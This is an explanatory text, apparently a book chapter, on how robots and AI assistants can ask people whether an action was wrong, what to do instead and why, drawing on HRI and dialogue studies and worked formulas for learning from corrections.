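*Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) compared explicit, implicit and no confirmation in 152 conversations between 39 students and an American train information service.

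| Confirmation | User corrections per task | User turns per task | Willingness to use again (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.3 | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| Implicit | 4.6 | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| None | 7.1 | 16.2 | 1.7 |

Users preferred explicit confirmation even though implicit confirmation took fewer turns. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confirmation type, because the explicit version also controlled the conversation and restricted what users could say at each point, which made their speech easier to recognise. Speech recognition has also improved greatly, so a current system would need far fewer corrections.

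Users prefer explicit questions when something has gone wrong. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when a conversation contained no errors, and explicit confirmation when it contained errors. Krahmer and colleagues suggest that a system confirm implicitly while things are going well and switch to explicit questions when the user shows signs of trouble.

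An agent that is unsure what a frown means should normally ask explicitly whether its last action was wrong. After a plain "no, not like that", the agent knows it made an error, so it can state its best guess about the problem and let the person object. If acting on that guess would be hard to undo, it should still give the person time to object first. Varying the type of question may also help. *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* (Komatani, Ono and colleagues, 2022) found that a system that asks about words it doesn't know annoyed users when it repeated the same type of question.

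### Answers that are too kind

Like the frowning participant in the dance experiment, people don't always tell a robot that it did badly, and the robot's manner can make it harder for them to be honest.

In *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), 21 people made a pretend omelette with three versions of a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. One version worked silently and without errors. Another was silent but dropped an egg. The third also dropped an egg, but it could talk, and it apologised with an exaggeratedly sad face. At the end, it asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job of kitchen assistant, but it could understand only "yes" and "no".

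At least nine participants seemed at a loss for an answer. Five said they felt more on the spot because they couldn't qualify a "no". One said "maybe", which the robot didn't recognise, and then "yes". That participant later chose the silent, error-free robot for the job. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" in their notes.

The question was unusually personal because it concerned the robot's overall performance and its job. Many of the kind answers may also have been sincere, since 15 of the 21 did prefer the talking robot. A question about a route, such as "Was it wrong to take the mug over the laptop?", should be easier to answer honestly. A robot can further reduce the pressure to be kind by asking before it apologises and keeping its face neutral while it waits.

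When a person hides an error out of kindness, the agent misses that error and may also mislabel the data used to train its reaction detector. In the earlier example, a detected reaction meant a 60% chance that the robot's action was wrong. Suppose that, when asked, the person admits to disliking only three quarters of the wrong actions and never rejects an acceptable one. "Yes, it was wrong" would then confirm an error, but "it was fine" would still leave a 27% chance of one, which is higher than the 20% before the reaction was detected. More than a quarter of the recordings labelled as false alarms would show real displeasure, and a detector trained on them would learn to ignore it. The agent should give these labels less weight unless the person gives another cause for the reaction, such as "No, I was reading an email."

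### Making room for "partly" and "it depends"

A strict yes or no can also produce wrong answers from people who are trying to be accurate. When Cakmak and Thomaz's robot asked whether it could pour cereal in a certain way, 17 of 18 people gave a plain yes or no. But some mentioned reservations only in a questionnaire afterwards. One person who had said "yes" noted there that the motion would work only with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes" and "possibly". Language models have made such answers much easier to interpret than they were in 2012.

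An answer of "partly" means the action had both good and bad parts. The agent should leave its values unchanged and ask which part was wrong, or let the person mark it. Recording the answer as half a "yes" would put some blame on every step and too little on the faulty one.

"It depends" means the action is acceptable in some situations. After a plain "yes, it was wrong", the coffee robot might avoid passing over laptops altogether. If the person says "it depends", the robot should avoid the route for now and find out when it is acceptable, which might depend on whether the lid is open or how full the mug is.

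These answers also let a polite person say something mild and true, an option the participants in the BERT experiment didn't have. Some people will say "partly" to soften "yes, it was wrong", so the agent may ask a follow-up question about an action that had no good part. The person then has to answer another question, but that is better than recording a false approval.

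## Asking what the agent should have done instead

Once the person has confirmed that it was wrong to carry the mug over the laptop, the coffee robot can ask "What should I have done instead?" The person can pick from a list, describe the right action, move the robot's arm onto a better path, or demonstrate the whole delivery from the start. If the agent writes text, the person can rewrite it.

### From the answer to a new action

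The robot should name the action it is asking about, as in a confirmation question, and hold still while the person answers. It then has to turn the answer into a movement it can perform. It should also store the old and new actions together, with a record of the situation, so it can learn from the difference.

If the robot offers a list, it can include only routes it knows how to follow, so it can carry out any route the person picks: "Should I go round the far side, go round the near side, or wait until you close the lid?" But if the list leaves out what the person wants, they may pick the least bad option, so it should include "none of these". A writing agent can list the changes users are most likely to request. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) used logs of real chats to test whether language models can predict these requests. Some were inherently hard to predict, so Kikuta trained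 a model to hold back suggestions that were probably wrong. Among the suggestions that remained, the chance that at least one of five was right rose by 12 to 25 percentage points.

A person answering in words can suggest an action that isn't on any list, but the robot then has to work out what "go round the back" means on this table. If the person moves the robot instead, it has no words to interpret. *FlowCorrect* (2026) distinguishes absolute corrections, in which the person takes full control and specifies the complete action, from relative corrections, in which they add a nudge to the robot's own movement. A new demonstration makes sense if most of the delivery was wrong, but it wastes effort if only the crossing was wrong.

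A robot that has already started a task may have to retrace its movements before it can use the answer. In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot began the wrong task and received the right instruction after three short sequences of movements. It then completed the right task in 7% of attempts. Retracing its movements first raised this to 91%, because it returned the robot to a position from which it could do the new task.

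*Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) describes robots for people who change their own instructions halfway through a task. The robot checks whether it can start the new action immediately or must first undo a finished step, for example by putting an object back. It also has to recognise a correction, since "pick up a box from the blue table" could be an additional task unless the person begins with a word such as "actually". A robot that has just asked the correction question has less trouble with this, because it expects a correction.

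### Better than before, or the only right action

Suppose the person answers by leading the arm round the far side of the laptop. The robot could conclude only that this route is better than the one it took:

R(far side) > R(over the laptop)

Or it could conclude that the far side is right and every other route is unacceptable. Behaviour cloning, the standard way to learn by imitation, leads to the second conclusion because it treats the person's action as an exact target. It adjusts the policy π to minimise

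loss = −log π(far side)

The loss is lowest when the policy gives the far side a probability of 1 and everything else 0. But the person may have chosen the far side only because they were standing there, and would have been just as happy with the near side. The robot now gives the near side the same zero probability as the route over the laptop. If someone puts a vase on the far side, the robot has no reason to prefer the near side to crossing the laptop again.

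Treating the answer as a comparison avoids this mistake, but the robot then learns only that the person prefers the far side to the laptop route. It learns nothing about the near side or a route over the person's lap.

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, propose a compromise in which each correction defines a set of acceptable actions. In one version, the robot accepts any action a that is close enough to the person's:

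‖a − aₕ‖ ≤ (1 − ε) ‖aᵣ − aₕ‖

Here aᵣ is the robot's action, aₕ is the person's, and ε is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how literally the robot takes the correction. If the robot's path ran over the middle of the laptop and the person moved it 40 cm to one side, then with ε = 0.5 the robot accepts any path between 20 and 60 cm from the middle. As ε approaches 1, the range shrinks to the 40 cm path. Another version accepts any path far enough in the direction of the correction, which here could mean every path beyond 20 cm. Further corrections narrow the set of accepted paths.

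Li and colleagues compared these approaches on four simulated tasks. The teacher was a scripted expert that gave accurate corrections, corrections with random errors, or small nudges in the right direction. The table shows the average success rates.

| How the robot treats a correction | Accurate | With random errors | Small nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target (diffusion policy, a common imitation method) | 96% | 34% | 2% |
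| Better than the robot's action | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| Set around the person's action | 97% | 93% | 0% |
| Set in the direction of the correction | 95% | 91% | 93% |

Treating the person's correction as the exact target worked well only when the teacher was accurate. Learning only that the correction was better than the original action did badly throughout, because a flexible policy can rank the two correctly and still favour other bad actions. Li and colleagues argue that such comparisons give simpler policies enough guidance. Assuming that the best action lay in a set around the person's action failed when the person gave only small nudges, because the best action could lie well beyond the nudge.

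Real people also give small nudges. Someone with one free hand might push the arm 5 cm away from the laptop when they would prefer 40 cm. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) describes corrections as slight improvements that need not be close to the person's ideal. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) similarly states the key assumption that the robot's motion scores higher after the correction than before.

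A robot that treats each nudge as an exact target can also get worse when it learns from old corrections. After several pushes, it may stay 20 cm from the middle of the laptop. If it trains again on the first push, whose target was 5 cm, it will move back towards the laptop. Li and colleagues note that such methods often have to discard older corrections. A robot that recorded the first push as "farther than 0 cm" can keep that correction.

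### Combining corrections with other teaching

The robot arm in Mehta and Losey (2022), *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, learns one reward function from demonstrations, corrections and rankings of its own attempts. When a person pushes the arm off part of its path r and onto a new path c, the robot calculates

P(c is better than r) = e^R(c) / (e^R(c) + e^R(r))

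If the two paths have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If c scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward function, a neural network, to push this probability towards 100%.

The robot also makes slightly distorted copies of the person's path, c, and learns to score c above them. This assumes that c is better than any path near it, though a very different route could be better. A 5 cm nudge would violate this assumption, since a copy slightly farther from the laptop would be better.

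The robot treats demonstrations the same way, comparing each complete path with distorted copies of it. For rankings, it applies the formula to pairs of its own attempts.

In simulations, the robot learned to carry coffee without crossing a laptop, or to keep the cup close to the table. With six pieces of feedback, it did best when it received two of each kind. Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, with five people on each of three tasks. The combined method produced better motions than two earlier methods on all three tasks, and better motions than a third method on one task. People rated it the best learner, but did not find it significantly easier to teach. The methods differed in their algorithms as well as their feedback, so the user study doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

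The neural network does better when the robot lacks a feature that matters to the person. In some simulations, one older method, which used a weighted sum of features, had only one feature, the distance to the goal. It treated every push as evidence about that distance, even when the simulated person was moving the cup away from the laptop. When the robot had all the relevant features, the older methods did as well as the neural network or better.

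### Spoken corrections while the robot works

A person too far away to push the robot's arm can still speak to it. The robot in *No, to the Right* (2023) accepts remarks such as "Tilt down a little bit!" at any point in a task. *Hi Robot* (2025) also lets people interrupt, and its robot can ask for clarification. After the robot follows an interruption such as "leave it alone", the person can tell it to resume the earlier task.

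*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) trained a robot on the spoken corrections it received. On three long two-armed tasks, the robot's success rate was 20% higher than the original policy's, with no other new supervision. But the robot could follow only corrections it had the movement skills to carry out, and it still made many errors when a person corrected it as it worked.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, studied which failures a spoken correction can repair. They ran two robot policies on 90 simulated tasks and classified the instructions that led to failures. In about half, the robot misunderstood the instruction, for example by taking the bowl in the middle of the camera image when "the middle bowl" meant the middle of a row on the table. In about a quarter, it chose the wrong object. In slightly fewer, it reached the right object but misjudged how far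 or how hard to move. In the rest, it gave up after the first step.

Their system converts a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a small change in the robot's movement at that time. This can correct a misjudged movement but can't redirect the robot to another bowl. When the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it missed objects it had previously picked up. In two tests with familiar objects, corrections raised its success from 10 of 30 attempts to 30 of 30. The robot failed every attempt to fold a shirt or stack boxes, with or without a correction, because it could not plan beyond the first step.

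The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, and ordinary users may be less precise. GPT-5 mini, which watched the same videos of simulated failures, wrote no correction that worked. A robot that can tell what kind of mistake it made should choose its question accordingly. If it reached the right object, it can ask how much farther to move. Otherwise, it should ask which object the person meant or what steps to follow.

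### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that collected its own training examples from its conversations. After each user message, a classifier estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was below 0.5, the chatbot replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It stored the answer and asked for a new topic. If the estimate was above 0.5, it stored the user's message as an example to imitate.

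In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were lines the chatbot could have used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The others included instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!", and lists of options. Hancock and colleagues left the answers unedited and trained the chatbot to predict what answer a user would give, as a second task alongside choosing its next line. Both tasks used the same neural network, so the chatbot could learn from an instruction without repeating it in conversation.

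The researchers collected 60,000 answers for training, along with 60,000 messages from users who seemed satisfied. They measured how often the chatbot could pick the right next line from 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between people, its accuracy was 30.3%. Adding the answers raised this to 37.8%, and adding the messages as well raised it to 39.7%. With 131,000 initial examples, accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 45.8% with the answers and 46.3% with both. On average, 20,000 answers helped about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages, probably because each answer addressed a mistake the chatbot had made.

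The classifier was a good trigger for the question. After training on 1,000 examples, it caught 84% of dissatisfied users, and 84% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers instead predicted mistakes from the chatbot's uncertainty about its next line, the best settings caught nearly all the mistakes, but only about 39% of the alarms were correct. The classifier's test was easier than real use because it left out replies that users rated 2 out of 5, where their displeasure was less clear. The users were also paid to chat, so they may have been more willing than most people to write a better line for the chatbot.

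### Learning from edits

People who use writing assistants often correct a draft before the agent can ask what they wanted. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to learn from these edits in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. A model can learn to produce the edited text, to prefer it to the original draft, or to write drafts that need less editing. They tested the first two, using a language model to simulate users with hidden preferences about summaries and emails. A thorough editor applied every preference to each draft, while a partial editor applied only some.

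They then measured how much editing new drafts needed, relative to their length, to satisfy the thorough editor. Without training, the figure for summaries was about 0.95. Treating edits as targets reduced it to 0.54 with thorough edits but only to 0.93 with partial ones. Treating edits as improvements raised it to 1.08 with thorough edits and reduced it to 0.83 with partial ones. Combining the two approaches reduced it to 0.21 with thorough edits and 0.36 with partial ones.

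For emails, by contrast, treating edits as improvements worked best with both editors, and the combined training barely helped when the edits were partial. Misra and colleagues therefore tried deploying several trained versions and gradually favouring whichever needed the least editing. This method was rarely the best in a given test, but it had the smallest worst-case shortfall.

An edit may also contain information the agent didn't have. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the agent wrote the draft. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed notes from 30,000 patient visits, drafted by a commercial AI product and edited by clinicians. They estimated that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support. A model trained to reproduce such edits may learn to invent plausible results.

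Jeong and colleagues tested this with hospital records and simulated edits that brought each draft closer to a clinician's summary. After training on all the edits, three small language models included more of what clinicians had written, but also more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 to identify unsupported edits and reversed them before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

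They also tried removing edits that reflected one clinician's personal style. When GPT-5.5 judged which edits were personal, it agreed with experts on only 13 of 25, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. An agent that can question the user can more simply ask whether to make the same change in future drafts and where any new information came from.

### When the person can't give a useful correction

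People can often see that a result is bad without knowing what would be good. A developer may dislike the layout of a web page but be unable to design a better one, so asking them for the right layout is asking them to do the assistant's job. The developer may still be able to give a direction, such as "less crowded", or choose between two new versions. If neither helps, the assistant can ask what was wrong with the original layout.

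A person can push a robot's arm away from a laptop, but they can't use a push to show some other preferences, such as that an open cup should never stand beside a laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person change the scene instead. The robot replays its path in a virtual copy of the scene, and the person moves objects until the path is acceptable. If they move only the laptop, the robot can infer that the objection was about the laptop.

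The method also helps with corrections that are right in one situation but misleading in others. In one test, the laptop stood next to a cup that the robot did not need to avoid. When the researchers corrected the robot's path, every model learned to avoid the area where both objects had been. When they moved the laptop instead, the best model learned to avoid the laptop wherever it was. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show whether other people would find this way of teaching natural.

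A robot that learns a reward function from a push can apply it elsewhere. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person pushes the robot closer to one table, and the robot then also moves closer to a second table. But a push changes several features at once, and the robot may give weight to all of them. Ngui and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced this unintended learning by updating only the feature that changed most. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) recommends interpreting several pushes together, since they may contain more information than each does alone.

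Repeating a correction without learning when it applies can do more harm than good. In one of Kwon and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. It failed in 9 of 50 attempts. When the researchers applied the same correction to all 50, it fixed 5 of the failures but caused 8 attempts that had succeeded without it to fail.

The robot in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) stores spoken corrections, such as "grasp the cup from the top", as skills it can reuse in related tasks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to widen a correction's scope. The robot learns to keep coffee away from all electronics after a person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" This guess is sensible, but the person may not mind coffee near an old calculator. The robot can check by asking, "Should I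 keep drinks away from your other electronics too?"

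## Asking why the action was wrong

A person who leads the robot's arm round the far side of the laptop shows it a better route, but the robot still has to guess which difference between the two routes mattered. It can instead ask why the first route was wrong. If the person answers "It was right over my laptop", the robot can give more weight to its distance from laptops. That weight affects every route it plans afterwards, including routes across tables where nobody has corrected it.

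### Three ways to ask for a reason

The robot can ask an open question, such as "Why was it wrong to go that way?" The person answers in their own words and can name something the robot doesn't measure, such as steam from the mug fogging the screen. The robot then has to match the answer to a feature it already measures or create a new one.

The robot can also offer a menu: "Was it my speed, the height of the mug, how close I came to you, or how close I came to the laptop?" Each option corresponds to one weight, so the answer needs little interpretation. Like a list of routes, the menu needs an option such as "something else" or "I don't know".

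The robot can also suggest a reason by asking, "Was I too close to the laptop?" From a "yes," the robot learns that the relevant feature is its distance from the laptop and that this distance should be greater. A "no" rules out only one possibility, so this form suits a robot that already has a strong suspicion. But a person who objected to something else may agree because the suggestion sounds reasonable.

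After any of these questions, the robot updates its weights, plans a new route and says what it has understood, for example "I'll keep drinks farther from your laptop." The person can then object if the robot has misunderstood.

### From a reason to a different route

To update its weights, the robot needs a model of how people choose the reason they give. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, provide one for menus. The person compares two paths and names the feature most responsible for their preference. The probability that they name feature f is

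P(f) = e^(βθ_f d_f) / (e^(βθ₁d₁) + … + e^(βθₖdₖ))

Here d is how much the two paths differ in a feature, θ is the weight the person gives that feature, and β is how reliably they pick the feature that matters most. People are therefore most likely to name a feature they care about that differs a lot between the paths.

Suppose the robot compares its route over the laptop with the route round the far side, which is lower, farther from the laptop and farther from the person's face, with a difference of 1 in each feature. The robot assumes that the person cares about exactly one of these features, with a weight of 2, and considers all three equally likely. If it learns only that the person prefers the far route, these probabilities don't change, because all three possibilities predict that preference equally well. If the person also says "It was the laptop", and β is 1, the probability that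 the person cares about laptop distance rises from 33% to 79%.

The robot's expected weight for laptop distance rises with it, from 0.67 to 1.57. Suppose the robot is at another table, where nobody is sitting, and can either pass over a laptop or make a detour. The detour increases laptop distance by 1 but loses one point for the extra travel. Before the answer, the robot would have passed over the laptop, because it expected to gain only 0.67 points by avoiding it. After the answer, it expects to gain 1.57 points, so it makes the detour.

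### Adding a reason to a comparison

Basu and colleagues developed this method to teach self-driving cars a person's preferred driving style. Earlier systems showed people two paths and asked which was better. Their system also asked people which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, most influenced their choice.

The researchers first simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 questions each. Adding the feature question brought the system's estimates closer to the true weights and improved the resulting driving, even when the simulated users made mistakes. In another test with one set of true weights, the system also learned better when users could answer "I don't know" to the feature question. But learning became much worse when the researchers added a prediction of these skipped answers to the method for selecting questions.

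Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind. The researchers used the answers to create two driving styles for each student, and showed the student both styles in ten test scenarios. The students chose the style learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This shows that people can give useful reasons when they choose from a short list of features they understand. It doesn't show that a feature question is more useful than an extra comparison, because the style learned with feature questions drew on two answers per question and the other style drew on only one.

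The feature question may also have made the comparisons easier. In a pilot study, people compared paths more accurately when they also had to name a feature. Basu and colleagues suggest this may be because their system chose pairs of paths that differed in only a few features. A robot asking about a mistake could do the same by showing its route beside an alternative that differs mainly in how far it passes from the laptop.

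### Finding the feature to ask about

The robot that Merker and colleagues built works out for itself which feature to ask about. It asks when a person's demonstrations are ambiguous. It does not respond to negative reactions, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a robot should ask after one.

The method relies on people controlling the features they pay attention to. If someone demonstrates a delivery ten times and always thinks about keeping the mug upright, its tilt will vary little. If they forget about the laptop, the mug's distance from it will vary widely. Some features naturally vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features. The robot used these simulations to estimate how much each feature varies when a person attends to it and when they don't.

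The robot then considers every set of features that the person might have neglected and calculates

P(set | v) ∝ P(set) × P(v₁ | o₁) × … × P(vₖ | oₖ)

where each v is the variance of one feature across the demonstrations, and each o records whether the set counts that feature as neglected. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is eight times as likely if the person neglected it. Adding the laptop to a set then makes that set eight times as plausible, if the two sets were equally plausible beforehand. The robot picks the most probable set.

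A feature, such as the distance to an apple on the table, can also vary because the person doesn't care about it. To avoid pointless questions, a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task. The robot names the remaining uncertain features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

The robot learns how far to stay from the laptop mainly from the new demonstrations, and how much to tilt the mug mainly from the old ones. So if the person lets the mug tip slightly while concentrating on the laptop, the robot does not learn that tipping is acceptable.

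In simulations, a robot arm started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four important features, then received up to five more. When one feature was neglected, the robot did better by asking about the features it had identified than by asking about random ones, and it did nearly as well as a version that knew the neglected features in advance. When two were neglected, the size of the advantage depended on which two. The method also worked when the researchers added four irrelevant objects to the table.

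Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the route it planned to take, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers scored the routes the robot learned to prefer on a scale where the worst and best available routes are one point apart.

| Before asking for demonstrations | Change in score | Reported workload | Preferred by |
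|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Showed its planned route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only the differences in score between naming the feature and the other two approaches were statistically significant. The gain was small and depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers treated old and new demonstrations alike, naming the feature lowered the score by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three approaches, the differences were no longer significant. But a robot can justify that weighting only if it knows what the person was concentrating on, and after naming a feature it has good reason to think it does.

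Watching the planned route helped people less than hearing the robot name the feature. In 9 of 24 cases, people who had watched the route reported concentrating only on features the robot already understood, compared with 1 of 24 when the robot named the feature. However, the robot always named the right feature in this study, and participants knew all four goals from the start. The experiment therefore tests whether people can act on a well-chosen question, not how often the robot would choose well with real demonstrations.

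A robot could use the same variance check after a frown. If the person probably neglected laptop distance in their demonstrations and the robot has just passed over a laptop, it makes sense for the robot to propose a reason by asking, "Was I too close to the laptop?" Merker and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that a robot could ask whether an uncertain feature matters before it requests demonstrations.

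### Learning from complaints in free text

Menus and proposed reasons work only for features the robot already has. Language models make open questions more practical because they can interpret an unexpected answer and write the code for a new feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a robot that learned to keep coffee away from all electronics after one complaint about a laptop. The paper's method, FLEX, turns an answer into a new feature in three steps.

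A language model first checks whether the robot's existing features cover the complaint, and adds a new feature if they don't. It then widens features that seem too narrow, for example from laptops to electronics. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. The complaint determines only which features the robot considers, and the robot still learns their weights from demonstrations.

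On seven simple navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is ideal behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. A language model that rewrote the whole feature list in one step scored between 0.64 and 0.99, so splitting the work into steps made the results more consistent. In simulated arm tasks with five successive complaints, FLEX learned the preference after one or two and kept performing well when the objects changed. The other methods got worse as complaints accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features.

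Twelve people then typed their own complaints about a simulated robot. They rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than two of the other methods. But the researchers had told them what to prefer, and the preferences were conventional, such as keeping a lit candle away from tissues. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive, because the language model relies on common sense to interpret the complaint.

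For a chatbot, a complaint can change the model's behaviour without any list of features. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains that they wanted only "yes" or "no". The method then compares how likely the model was to write each token, meaning a word or part of a word, with and without knowledge of the complaint:

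signal = log P(token | request, complaint) − log P(token | request)

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. Suppose the model would follow "yes" with a comma 60% of the time, but only 6% when given the complaint. The signal for the comma is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. The signal for "yes" is close to zero if the complaint hardly changes its probability. Comparing the probabilities thus shows which part of the answer the complaint refers to.

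*Text2Grad* (2025) trains a separate model to critique an answer and mark individual passages as good or bad. These marks guide the training of the model that wrote the answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) instead proposes keeping feedback as text, because converting it to a single score discards the reasons. The hope is that a model trained on answers with mixed reviews can learn to write one that would earn only praise, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean by combining things it has seen separately.

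All these methods need a complaint that the model can interpret. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) makes this assumption explicit in a mathematical model where the agent never sees its reward and learns only from feedback in words. If a user writes just "no", the agent has to ask why to get a reason it can learn from. A more detailed complaint can still mislead the agent if it links the complaint to the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues, who trained models on users' complaints, assumed that each complaint was about the latest answer, but they note that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one.

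### Do reasons generalise best?

A correct reason should carry over to new situations better than a correction, because the reason identifies what the situations have in common. The experiments support this only indirectly. Basu and colleagues compared preferences with and without reasons, Merker and colleagues compared ways of requesting demonstrations, and the FLEX experiments compared ways of using the same complaints. None of them tested whether asking "Why was that wrong?" after a negative reaction leads to better results on new tasks than asking "What should I have done instead?"

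A robot can make little use of a reason it can't represent. Suppose the person objects to steam fogging their screen, but the only reason on the menu is distance from the laptop. If they choose that, the robot will needlessly keep cold drinks away from laptops and may still put hot soup under a wall-mounted monitor. An open question would reveal the real reason, but to act on it the robot must be able to detect steam, or at least identify which foods and drinks are hot.

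Even when a robot understands the relevant feature, the right action can be unclear. In the experiment by Merker and colleagues, people interpreted the robot's uncertainty about distance to the laptop in opposite ways. Some showed it how to work at a safe distance and moved the arm closer than they had under the other conditions, while others moved it as far away as possible. The answer "It was about the laptop" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how much distance is enough. FLEX can't learn the right distance from words either. If a person says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it only checks that it has a feature for the laptop and ignores the request for more distance.

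A mistaken reason also does more damage than a mistaken correction. If the person pushes the arm the wrong way, a robot that only copies the new path will have one bad route. A robot that learns the wrong weight for a feature may make poor choices wherever that feature appears.

Reasons and corrections therefore work well together. The robot can learn which feature to change from "It was right over my laptop", and roughly how far to change it from a push of 40 cm. FLEX and the robot built by Merker and colleagues both use words to identify the feature and demonstrations to learn how to handle it. After a minor mistake, the robot may need only the reason, since it can try a slightly wider route next time and see whether the person still objects.

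### Whether people know their own reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgments. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

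Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often answer such questions by thinking of a plausible cause, not by remembering how they reached the judgment. This is a particular problem when the agent suggests a reason and asks the person to confirm it. In another of their experiments, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hallway. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but when asked about it, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Someone who frowned at the robot's speed might similarly agree, if asked, that the robot was too close to the laptop.

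Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many of these experiments used questions that people could not be expected to answer accurately. Some questions came too long after the event. Others required people to generalise, or to explain why they had behaved differently from a group they had never seen. In one case, researchers told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they thought they had, which encouraged people to make up a theory.

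Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report their reasons much more accurately if the question comes immediately and concerns a specific event. In one experiment they cite, people sorted cards and explained each placement, and their reasons matched what they had done in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But a person sorting cards is consciously applying a rule, whereas someone may frown at a robot before putting the objection into words.

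Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this with choices closer to everyday preferences. People chose 100 times between two homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another (1 would be a perfect match). It was 0.57 when people chose between films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

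The researchers also showed each person's choices to someone else, who earned a bonus for guessing the weights accurately. These observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. A robot that has only watched a person is in the observers' position, so it can probably learn something by asking.

The conditions favoured accurate answers, since participants saw the attributes listed and knew in advance to pay attention to how they chose. Even so, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would do well. The robot should therefore treat a stated reason as strong but fallible evidence and check it against later reactions. If the person blames the laptop and then frowns at a route that stays far from it, the reason was probably wrong or incomplete. The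 robot can allow for this by using a lower β for that person in the formula from Basu and colleagues.

### When nothing was wrong

If the person was frowning at an email, not at the agent's action, asking "Why was that wrong?" may lead them to invent a reason, since people can justify even judgments they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people repeatedly picked the better of two AI answers. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the answers after the choice. Some people didn't notice and justified picking the answer they had rejected. Others reported no swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a person's reason can sometimes reveal that the question was based on a mistake.

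People are more likely to invent a reason when pressed for one. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the researchers asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that didn't match the patterns. If a person answers "I'm not sure, it just felt wrong", the robot should accept that and ask for a better route or offer two alternatives.

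Invented reasons can add up quickly. In the earlier example, the robot's detector fired 25 times in 100 actions, and 10 of those 25 actions were acceptable. Suppose the robot asks "Why was that wrong?" each time, and the person gives a true reason for every real error but invents one for half of the acceptable actions. The robot then collects 20 reasons, and 5 of them are false.

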